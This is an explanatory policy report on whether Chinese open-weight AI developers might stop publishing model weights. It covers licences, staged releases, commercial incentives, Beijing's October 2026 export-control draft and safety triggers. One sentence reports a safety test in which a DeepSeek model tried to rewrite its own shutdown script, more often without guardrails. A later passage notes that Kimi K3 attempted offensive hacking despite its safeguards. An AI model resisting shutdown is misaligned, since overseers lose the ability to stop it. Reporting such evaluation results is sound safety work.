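# What would happen if the leading open-weight AI developers stopped releasing their best models

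## What the open frontier is and what it would mean for its developers to stop

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's own service or through hosts the developer has approved. A few developers, most of them Chinese, publish open-weight models that are nearly as capable as the closed ones. *Open-weight models*, a running record kept by the research group Epoch AI, found that they trailed by an average of four months in May 2026.

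The open frontier is the most capable open-weight model at a given date, and the closed frontier is the most capable closed model available to the public. Companies, universities and governments build on the open frontier, so they depend on a few firms that have no duty to publish another model. If those firms stopped, the effects would depend first on what they now provide when they publish a model.

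### Weights, downloads and licences

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which encode what the model has learned about language, facts and reasoning. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without further help from the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular task, and they can do both while keeping confidential data on their own machines. According to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the state newspaper People's Daily, the commercial attraction is that a business gets a capable base model without paying to train one.

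With a paid service, the customer sends text to the developer's computers and gets an answer back. The developer sets the price, can refuse a customer or a country, can change or retire the model, and can filter what goes in and what comes out. Those filters do not come with a downloaded model, as 刘 (2026) noted in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report on a new safety policy from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. People who run the downloaded weights have to add their own filters if they want any. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters on.

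Open-weight models are free to download, but running them costs money. The largest have close to three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that makes a file of nearly three terabytes, far too large for any home computer to run. Most of these models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network works on each request. This reduces the computing needed for an answer, but the hardware normally still has to hold the whole file. Most users of a large open-weight model therefore rent it from a cloud host. Smaller models can need much less hardware. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), part of a regular survey of new open models, describes a 120-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker Nvidia that runs on a powerful laptop.

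Chinese companies and much of the press call all this "open source", which stretches the term. Open-source software comes as source code, the readable text that programmers build a program from, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A weights file is closer to the finished program. Users can alter it by training it further, but they cannot rebuild it or check what went into it, because the training data and much of the training code usually stay private. Some developers publish more than others. According to Brand and Lambert, Nvidia releases the vast majority of its data, Xiaomi has released some of the practice environments it used to train a recent model, and in October 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its models efficiently.

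The licence is separate from the file. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, a short software licence that permits almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the copyright notice stays attached. Other developers write their own terms.

### The leading releasers in December 2026

In 2025 the leading open-weight developers were DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). By late 2026 two more Chinese companies, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu, which makes GLM), had joined or passed them.

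| Developer | Recent leading model | Parameters (active per request) | Launch | Weights on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (about 104 billion) | 23 October 2026 | Public since early November |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | Undisclosed at launch | 23 November 2026 | Pending, no date |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | 16 November 2026 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 552 billion (16 billion) | October 2026 | Public, MIT licence |

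The DeepSeek entry is the company's newest model in Brand and Lambert's October survey, but it is a cheap model about a fifth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it may understate what DeepSeek can build. The GLM entry will be the first to become outdated. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that Z.ai's management expects to launch GLM-5.5 in December with about three trillion parameters, roughly four times as many as the company's existing 745-billion-parameter base.

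Rankings among these companies and their rivals change within days and depend on the measure used. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI ranked the older GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber skills. On 20 October, Brand and Lambert named a Xiaomi model as the best open one on the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched on 23 October, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that day that it scored 55 on the same tester's scale, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Its weights were still private, so it was not yet the open frontier.

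### Degrees of stopping

Closure is a developer's decision, voluntary or forced, to stop publishing the weights of its best models. Closure can be partial, and developers were already taking several of the milder steps by the end of 2026.

The mildest form of stopping is a delay, as in a staged release, where the developer opens its paid service first and publishes the weights later. Moonshot promised in its launch post on the Kimi site to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them available on 5 November, a wait of less than two weeks. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) put the promised wait for Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's flagship of August 2026, at about a week. Such delays make little difference to outside users compared with a lag of months.

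Z.ai has been less definite about GLM-5.4. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that the model appeared in the company's subscription for programmers on 23 November. That day, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), Z.ai said that it would open its API, the channel through which other companies' software calls the model, after a safety assessment, and that it planned to release the weights "responsibly". The API opened on 2 December, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026), but the weights had no release date. Until the weights are released, outsiders can't tell an open-ended delay from a refusal. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 also allows a gap between a model's online release and the release of its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model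 weights* (2026) reported that the company now assesses the two separately.

A restrictive licence comes next. The weights are public, but the terms exclude some users or uses. A developer might bar large companies or rival hosts, for example. The Hugging Face download page for *GLM-5.3* lists a licence named after the model, whereas DeepSeek's newest release uses the standard MIT licence. Brand and Lambert see licences in general becoming "more bespoke and exclusionary". Such restrictions constrain law-abiding firms but do very little to stop criminals, so a stricter licence can protect a developer's revenue while leaving the security risks of publication about the same.

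A developer can go further by publishing a smaller model and offering its flagship only as a paid hosted service. Alibaba did this in the autumn of 2026. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and kept the weights closed, a break with earlier Qwen flagships, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). By 4 December it had released the weights of a much smaller relative, as *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (TechNode, 2026) reported. The smaller model has 35 billion parameters, about one seventieth of the flagship's 2.4 trillion, and 3 billion of them are active at a time. A hobbyist with one good graphics card may hardly notice the change, since the flagship is too large to run at home. For the open frontier, the change amounts to closure by one of the four leading releasers, even though Alibaba still publishes models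 and a simple count of releases would show no break.

Regional withholding means excluding a particular territory in a model's licence or blocking downloads of the weights from there. Neither method keeps the weights out for long, because anyone elsewhere can pass on a copy, but a bank or a hospital will not build on a model it has no right to use. A government's refusal to buy a model is not regional withholding. Brand and Lambert describe an October 2026 order in which the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. DeepSeek withheld nothing, and everyone else could still download the weights.

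A developer that stopped completely would no longer publish open weights for models of any size. None of the four developers had done this by early December 2026, and DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights in the same document that set conditions on them.

### Why closure works only forward

A company that has published a model's weights cannot switch the model off for everyone at once, as it could if it only hosted the model. It can delete the file from its own page and put stricter terms on its next model, but the copies already on other people's machines will keep working without any connection to the developer. Many such copies exist. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, according to People's Daily, though that figure presumably includes many repeat downloads of small models. Far fewer people will have kept a three-terabyte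 file than a small one, but one intact copy is enough to make more.

Published weights can also be improved after their developer has lost interest in them, mainly through post-training, the further training of a finished base model to improve its skills and behaviour. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, with permission for developers anywhere to download, run and adapt them, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). It then made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more post-training, and its score on Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Similarly, the Xiaomi model that led the open rankings on 20 October reuses the previous version's base models and adds far more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

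Both companies were improving their own models, with training systems that few others have. Their results are good evidence that a finished base model can still be improved, but weaker evidence that outsiders would improve it as much. Outsiders do build on published weights, though usually for narrower purposes. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, adapted Qwen to Southeast Asian languages. The Chinese display maker BOE trained a model for its factories on top of Chinese open models. Nvidia has long relied on DeepSeek models in preparing its own, according to Brand and Lambert, who wonder whether American restrictions on DeepSeek will also cover those Nvidia models.

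Closure therefore halts the supply of new models but leaves existing ones available. The day after a complete stop, every product built on open weights would still work, and the open frontier would be as capable as before. The loss would grow over time as closed models improved and fewer new open models followed. Closure is also limited as a safety measure, because if criminals did serious harm with an open-weight model, ending releases afterwards would not take that model away from them.

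### The six proposed triggers

People who expect the leading releasers to stop give six main reasons.

- Beijing could order its developers to keep their best weights private or inside China.
- American export controls could cut Chinese developers off from the chips they train on, so that strong new models come late or never.
- Commercial pressure could convince developers that a flagship earns more as a paid service than as a free download.
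- A developer's own safety policy could require it to hold back a model that reaches a capability threshold, a set level of dangerous ability.
- A serious misuse incident could push developers, or the governments above them, to end releases in a hurry.
- European regulation could make publication in the European Union risky enough that developers withhold their weights there.

Others expect releases to continue, mainly because free weights win users and outside developers that a paid service alone would not.

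The triggers differ in who stops, how suddenly, and whether anyone can reverse the decision. An order from Beijing could stop all four companies from releasing models within a week, and Beijing could lift it just as fast. Commercial closure would more likely happen one company and one flagship model at a time, as it has at Alibaba, and a company that regretted it could publish the withheld weights at any time. A safety threshold would hold back a particular model at a particular developer, which may release it once better safeguards or stronger rival models change the assessment. A misuse incident would come without warning, and the rules that governments write in response may remain after the alarm has passed. If a developer withheld its models only from Europe, the rest of the world would still have them, and the developer could restore European access by changing a licence. Export controls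 can slow the open frontier without any developer deciding to close. Washington can repeal a chip rule, but that would not give a company back the training it missed while it lacked chips.

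## The case that the leading developers will keep releasing weights

People who expect releases to continue think that publishing weights benefits a developer, at least one that is short of chips and little known abroad. Some of them run open-weight developers themselves. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, made his case in June 2026 in a post announcing the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The day before, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, and both models went offline for every customer. Tang responded by promising "radical openness", according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), and wrote that frontier intelligence should not be a privilege that a few can monopolise and revoke. In an internal memo that summer, he added that real safety comes from broad participation and oversight. The usual argument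 is that many outsiders find a system's flaws faster than one company's staff. The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, which described the memo, also pointed out that Z.ai's models have spread because they are free, so Tang's company benefits from the policy he recommends.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a more commercial argument to investors in May 2026, when he told them the company would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. According to Alex He's summary of the reasoning in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, a rival that downloads a frontier model still needs its own engineering skill and hardware to run it cheaply. DeepSeek can therefore give the model away and still compete on the price of serving it.

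Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, thinks openness also makes the models better. He said in August 2026 that Chinese developers learn from one another's work while American labs are "building in silos". Quartz (2026) reported that he would not be surprised to see China lead at the frontier by the end of 2027. Other developers took up DeepSeek's refinements to the mixture-of-experts design after early 2025, for example. But a company can publish a design in a paper and keep the weights private, so this argument supports open research more than open weights. Delangue also has an interest in open releases, since Hugging Face distributes the models.

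### Kimi K3 and the shortage of chips

The launch of Kimi K3 shows how a developer can gain by letting competitors sell its model. Moonshot opened K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026. Requests over the next 48 hours brought its computing cluster close to its limit, TechNode (2026) reported, and on 19 July the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions to keep serving existing subscribers. Moonshot acknowledged the strain on its GPUs in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*.

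Moonshot published K3's 1.56-terabyte weights on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies selling the model that day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $15 per million tokens it wrote back. Eleven days after the launch, customers Moonshot didn't have the capacity to serve could get the same model elsewhere. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, called this "an amplifying effect" in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, because the developer gets the use of computers that other companies have paid for.

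A developer that releases its weights can also get a share of what other companies earn by selling access to the model. Under the K3 licence, any business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, counting its affiliates, must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Almost every cloud platform that resells models is over that threshold, according to the blog Interconnected, while a company that runs K3 only for its own staff should owe nothing. Moonshot gives up little revenue from such companies, because few organisations can afford to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In August 2026, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their K3 revenue, according to a Reuters report relayed by China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).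 Those talks were at an early stage, but Moonshot had reportedly signed similar deals with smaller platforms, and Outlook Business names Chinasoft International as one partner.

A host that sells a million output tokens of K3 at the list price takes in $15, and a 30% share would give Moonshot $4.50. If Moonshot's own chips are all busy, it would have turned that customer away, so the whole $4.50 is a gain. A developer with idle chips could have served the customer itself, and would have earned more than $4.50 if running the model cost less than $10.50. Some of Moonshot's existing subscribers will also leave for other hosts, but new ones can take their places as long as there is a queue. Serving customers also uses chips that could be training the next model. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists this conflict among the reasons for Chinese start-ups to release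 their weights.

Chinese developers are short of chips mainly because the United States has restricted sales of advanced ones to China since 2022. Liang told his investors that China had only 5% of the computing power of the United States, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Chan claims that limited computing makes openness more attractive. It did not rule out closed models, since Moonshot's first Kimi model and the early work of the search company Baidu were both closed while the chip controls were in force. Stanford HAI describes Baidu as having moved to open weights later. These cases fit Chan's claim better than the conclusion of a Fortune commentary (2026) that American policy forced Chinese companies into open source.

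The shortage also only partly explains why Moonshot publishes its weights. It gives Moonshot a reason to want other companies to host K3, but Moonshot could arrange that through private contracts, as American developers do when they sell closed models through outside clouds. Its licence already requires every large host to sign a contract. Publishing the weights must therefore have benefits that those contracts would not provide. One, which Interconnected mentions, is gaining customers who will not send sensitive data to a Chinese company but can run a downloaded copy themselves. The others come mostly from being widely known and widely used.

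### Users, investors and national standing

Moonshot's first model attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later models to gain publicity. Doing so evidently did not stop customers from paying for its service. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after it released K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some business clients offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in return for priority on its computers.

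Download counts are the most quoted evidence of adoption. Hugging Face reported in August 2026 that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models about 2.045 billion times from its site that year, compared with 418 million times for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Fortune (2026) repeated Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) explains that this figure is higher because it includes downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Developers had also built 151,448 models on Qwen and 82,506 on Google's models, according to the Hugging Face report as quoted by Constellation Research.

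These numbers show that publishing small models benefits developers, but they are much weaker evidence about flagships. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads ever made from Hugging Face, according to baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), and Kimi K3 is at least 2,800 times the size of any of them. Every request for a file also counts as a download, so an automated system that fetches the same small model every morning adds to the total each time. Alibaba could stop publishing its largest models and keep nearly all of its downloads, and it has been doing roughly that since Qwen4-Max.

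Usage on OpenRouter is a better guide to demand for large models, though its customers probably care more about price than most. In *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Zhang (2026) reports that Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion of the platform's 69 trillion tokens in the week of 3–9 August 2026. People's Daily put the Chinese total for the week of 9–15 November at 119.1 trillion, about three and a half times as much. Chinese developers also had little competition among the largest open models. Zhang notes that the largest American open model stayed below 130 billion parameters in five of the seven months that Hugging Face covered, while the largest Chinese one ranged from 754 billion to 2.78 trillion. A company that releases its flagship model's weights under those conditions gets a great deal of attention.

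Investors have not so far treated openness as a defect. Z.ai's shares rose sharply around the release of GLM-5.2, according to GMT8 Press' *Zhipu Shares Surge as AI Restrictions Boost Confidence in China's Open-Source Strategy*, although the American order against Anthropic came at the same time and would have helped any rival. DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in May 2026, is clearer evidence. The Lowdown reported that the company raised 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from its founder, Liang. Other investors supplied the remaining 30 billion yuan for a company that Liang expected to keep giving away its best work. Webster adds that DeepSeek's fame showed other start-ups how an open release helps with recruiting, which is plausible but harder to measure.

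The Chinese state benefits as well. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares free weights to Huawei's expansion in telecoms: China gives away the model, sells the services around it and gains influence over the countries that come to depend on them. American restrictions make Chinese models easier to market. Lawfare recounts that Z.ai marketed GLM-5.2 as a model any business could download and run regardless of borders, and that a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Matt Sheehan, who researches Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the political advantages are too great for the Communist Party to give up lightly. Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in a speech the day after K3 launched.

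### Predictions of closure since 2025

Observers have been predicting that Chinese developers would close their models ever since DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Early on, when DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was still turning investors away, GZERO Media questioned how long he could keep doing so, since outside shareholders might end the free releases. He has since accepted outside investment, and DeepSeek has continued the free releases.

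In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk reported that some Chinese labs had begun to keep their newest weights private, and concluded that they could not afford to train expensive models and give them away. But GLM-5.2 came out in June. On 14 July, after reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its best models, Jamison (2026) wrote in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that China appeared to be choosing to restrict its technology rather than spread it. Moonshot launched K3 two days later and published the weights before the end of the month. China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), but the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were on Hugging Face by 5 November, TechNode reported.

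No general closure happened in this period, but the sceptics were partly right. Alibaba has behaved much as ChinaTalk predicted some labs would. It kept Qwen-3.7 closed, promised on 19 July to open Qwen-3.8, and then closed Qwen4-Max in November. Jamison made his claim conditional on the reports being true, and the October draft suggests that officials were preparing controls. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, written a few days after K3's launch, has held up best. It predicted a mixture of open and closed models.

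Most of these forecasts are hard to score. A prediction that Beijing will "eventually" act can't be proven wrong in any given year, and the optimists are no more precise. Alex He, for example, writes that China is likely to stay open "for now" but gives no probability or date.

### Whether the incentives will last

Each release shows that a developer thought a particular model worth publishing and that Beijing allowed it. Webster infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. They could judge a much more dangerous model differently, and no one could have predicted that change from a long run of weaker releases. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) predicts that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier.

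The commercial incentives may change at about the same point. A company with the second-best model has to offer something the leader does not, and free weights are an obvious choice. Alex He argues that companies that catch up or take the lead will have more reason to protect their weights. That may not be far off, since Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index at launch.

A developer that no longer needs other companies' computers would also lose part of its reason to publish. Alibaba is the closest test of this, because it owns China's leading cloud business and can sell its models there. It is also the only one of the four leading releasers to have closed its flagship model. One company is weak evidence, and Alibaba's changes of course over Qwen-3.7 and Qwen-3.8 suggest that its managers had not settled the matter. Still, the case fits the account of K3 rather well,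 since Moonshot published when its chips were fully used, while Alibaba, with its own cloud, held back. If Moonshot obtained enough chips, the same reasoning would start to favour keeping customers to itself. According to the Strategist article, Moonshot technicians said in May 2026 that the research team preferred open models, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones.

But demand may grow as fast as the supply of chips. A better model attracts more users, so a developer could double its computing capacity and still have to turn people away. Liang's argument holds even without a shortage, provided DeepSeek can keep running its models more cheaply than other hosts. If one company withdraws its flagship model, the others get more attention for theirs. These are good reasons to expect someone to keep publishing strong models as long as governments allow it, but much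 weaker reasons to expect any particular company to do so.

Even Tang has not ruled out keeping models closed. In May 2025 he wrote in People's Daily that China's AI industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs" that together would develop the ecosystem and safeguard national security. The weights of his company's GLM-5.4 still had no release date in early December 2026.

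## The case that Beijing will order its developers to close

A developer's reasons for publishing weights matter only while the Chinese government allows it to publish. Officials discussed limits on foreign access to China's best models in the summer of 2026, and in October they proposed export rules that cover the largest models but would still let companies publish weights almost automatically. The case for an order to close therefore depends on Beijing going further than it has proposed.

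### The Commerce Ministry talks

The main evidence that Beijing has considered such an order is a Reuters report of 8 July 2026, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had met with top technology companies over the previous month. The Commerce Ministry led the meetings, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended. The companies included Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models.

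Two of the sources said the participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, and the talks also covered models the companies had not yet released. According to one source, officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who can fund Chinese AI start-ups. Two sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters could not establish whether or when they would take effect. The ministry, the planning agency and the companies did not comment.

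This is good evidence that officials were considering restrictions, but much weaker evidence that they meant to adopt them. They had already shown that they would accept some commercial damage to keep AI technology in China. In April 2026 the planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in June the authorities tightened the rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese technology or data. Those measures hurt a few investors and founders, whereas a ban on publishing weights would drive away most of the foreign users that Chinese developers have won since 2025.

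Later in July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that officials were also asking companies whether foreign manufacturers such as TSMC should be barred from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, and that the measures could go into the next revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies.

### The proposal for three tiers

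Reuters found a hint of how restrictions might work in a roundtable of Chinese legal experts, held in May 2026 on the regulation of open-source AI. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The participants proposed sorting open releases into three tiers:

- Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to make a simple filing.
- More advanced technologies would have to pass a security review.
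- The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or restricted to use within China.

Restricting a model to domestic use would be hard if many Chinese companies held the weights, since any of them could pass a copy abroad. The top tier would therefore probably be limited to a hosted service, or to weights that only a few trusted organisations could hold.

The roundtable could not make rules, and a court journal does not set export policy. Sunny Cheung and Shijie Wang nevertheless argued in an August piece for the Jamestown Foundation that Beijing was moving toward a tiered system of this kind. Two months later the government published a draft that partly supports their argument.

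### The October draft

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. They do not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

The catalogue bans the export of technologies in its first part and restricts the export of those in its second, much longer part, according to a note to the English translation of MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025). The draft would put 14 of the new technologies in the prohibited part and 26 in the restricted part, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A carried by the state broadcaster's news service.

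The fullest account of which models the draft covers is 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. It gives three examples of numerical thresholds: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability among the top ten in the world. It does not specify whether a model must meet one or all of them. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business outlet Caixin, treats the parameter count alone as sufficient.

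Size is probably the easiest of the three tests to meet. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion total parameters, and Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion, are already over the limit, though DeepSeek's October model, at 552 billion, is well under it. To reach 10²⁶ operations, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 104 billion active parameters, would need to train on some 160 trillion tokens of text, several times what Chinese developers were reporting in 2025. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. The top-ten test will be awkward to apply, because a model can enter the top ten at launch and drop out a few weeks later.

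The draft would also control exports of some models because of their training data, whatever the models' size. It would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the class Chinese law ranks as most important to the state, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", the class below. It would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

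For a restricted model, the treatment depends on how it reaches foreign users:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Leaves online weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
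| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

With an automatic licence, the developer still has to file but should be able to export almost immediately. The spokesperson presented this as part of a policy of encouraging open source.

The draft therefore resembles the roundtable's three tiers, with two important differences. Large models would need a filing rather than the security review the legal experts wanted. The bans officials have described depend on a model's data or purpose, so none would stop a general-purpose model merely for being too capable.

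The draft is also milder than what officials discussed in July. It does not restrict API access, although officials had considered limits on closed models. They had also asked about stopping foreign factories from making Chinese-designed chips, but the draft gives automatic licences to companies that have chips made abroad. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers who took part in the consultations, told the account Yuyuan Tantian that the text reflected many of the companies' concerns and suggestions. The account had an interest in reassuring investors, but the changes since July fit what the lawyers said.

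### Registration and the first releases under it

One part of the October announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company must register on a ministry website to export any of the listed technologies, including for exports already under way. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Licensing Chinese technology for use abroad requires registration, and an open-weight licence does that for every foreigner who downloads the file. The company must state the recipient, the destination country and the expected value of the export, and it isn't obvious how a developer should do so for a free download that anyone can take.

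Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The announcement sets out only what companies must report and includes no step at which an official approves or refuses, although some English-language coverage, such as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), called this an approval. The two cases show that developers can complete the paperwork, but not how officials would treat a model that worried them.

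Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because it is so large. Moonshot launched it a week after registration began, and TechNode reported that the company later published the weights. Moonshot presumably had to register first, and if so, registration delayed the release by at most a day past the promised date.

Moonshot had also made the model less useful to hackers. It removed cyber-related material from the training data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), and said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company announced this eight days after the draft proposed controls on AI hacking tools, but it must have trained the model before then. The published draft therefore can't have been the cause, though officials had been consulting leading companies for months. Either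 way, a developer that expects trouble over a particular ability can try to remove it and still publish the model.

### How other Chinese laws could reach a weight upload

The catalogue falls under China's foreign trade law, whose regulations define a technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A company could have argued that giving a file away to everyone is none of these. The October draft weakens that argument because it lists open-sourcing among the exports that qualify for an automatic licence. If officials wanted to stop a release, they could require an ordinary licence instead and refuse it.

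Beijing could stop its companies from releasing model weights and still let them sell API access abroad. The American order that took Anthropic's models offline in June, by contrast, cut off paying customers. A company like Alibaba, which already keeps its flagship closed, would lose very little.

Beijing could also use the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers military goods and "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. A translator's note to MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) names the catalogue and two dual-use lists as China's main export control documents. The government regularly updates the dual-use licensing list, most recently in 商务部、海关总署's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), and could add model weights to it.

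The law also allows faster action. The authorities can place temporary controls on an unlisted technology for up to two years if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Exporters must also apply for a licence for an unlisted item if they know, or the authorities tell them, that exporting it may endanger national security. The authorities could therefore hold up a single model by notifying its developer, without publicly changing the rules.

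Beijing could also use a security review to block a release. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, the state can review any handling of data that may affect national security, and its decision is final. Training a model involves handling data, so officials could examine the training data before the developer released the weights. The legal basis for blocking a release would be strongest if the developer had used government or industrial records, and strained if the model was trained on ordinary web pages and code.

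China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public there. Public chatbots and the models behind them must pass a review, which *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by the German China-research institute MERICS, describes as a de facto licence. The rules don't directly cover model weights that a company uploads to an American website. But all four leading releasers also run services in China, so the regulator could delay a new model's launch there until its developer agreed to keep the weights private.

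The government may not need any of these laws. Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project, assumes that Beijing can stop a release "through legal or other means". A company that depends on official goodwill is unlikely to ignore a private request.

### Xi's speech and Webster's analysis

Beijing has the power to stop releases, so the disagreement is mostly about whether it will want to. Both sides cite Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xi called for China to encourage open source, and some commentators took that as settling the matter, according to The Strategist.

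Webster thinks they overlook half of what Xi said. The first of Xi's four views on the international development of AI was about openness and shared benefit, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He ended by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. Chinese policy routinely pairs development with security, and the regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving them equal weight. The phrase "open source and openness" also comes from a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed. Webster concludes that the government supports open models but has not decided how to balance them against security.

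Webster thinks dissidents' use of open models to organise against the Communist Party is unlikely to trigger an order to close, though foreign observers often suggest that the models will eventually help them organise. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor what users write. Developers also train some political discipline into the models. Running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware, which a dissident group would find hard to buy and operate unnoticed.

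Webster considers cyber threats to Chinese interests a more likely trigger. An American and British government evaluation found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at offensive hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting it. A later open model might match Mythos, the Anthropic model that found long-standing flaws in widely used software. Criminals could then use a Chinese model to attack Chinese systems. If they used it to cause a disaster elsewhere, China might face the kind of blame it faced over Covid.

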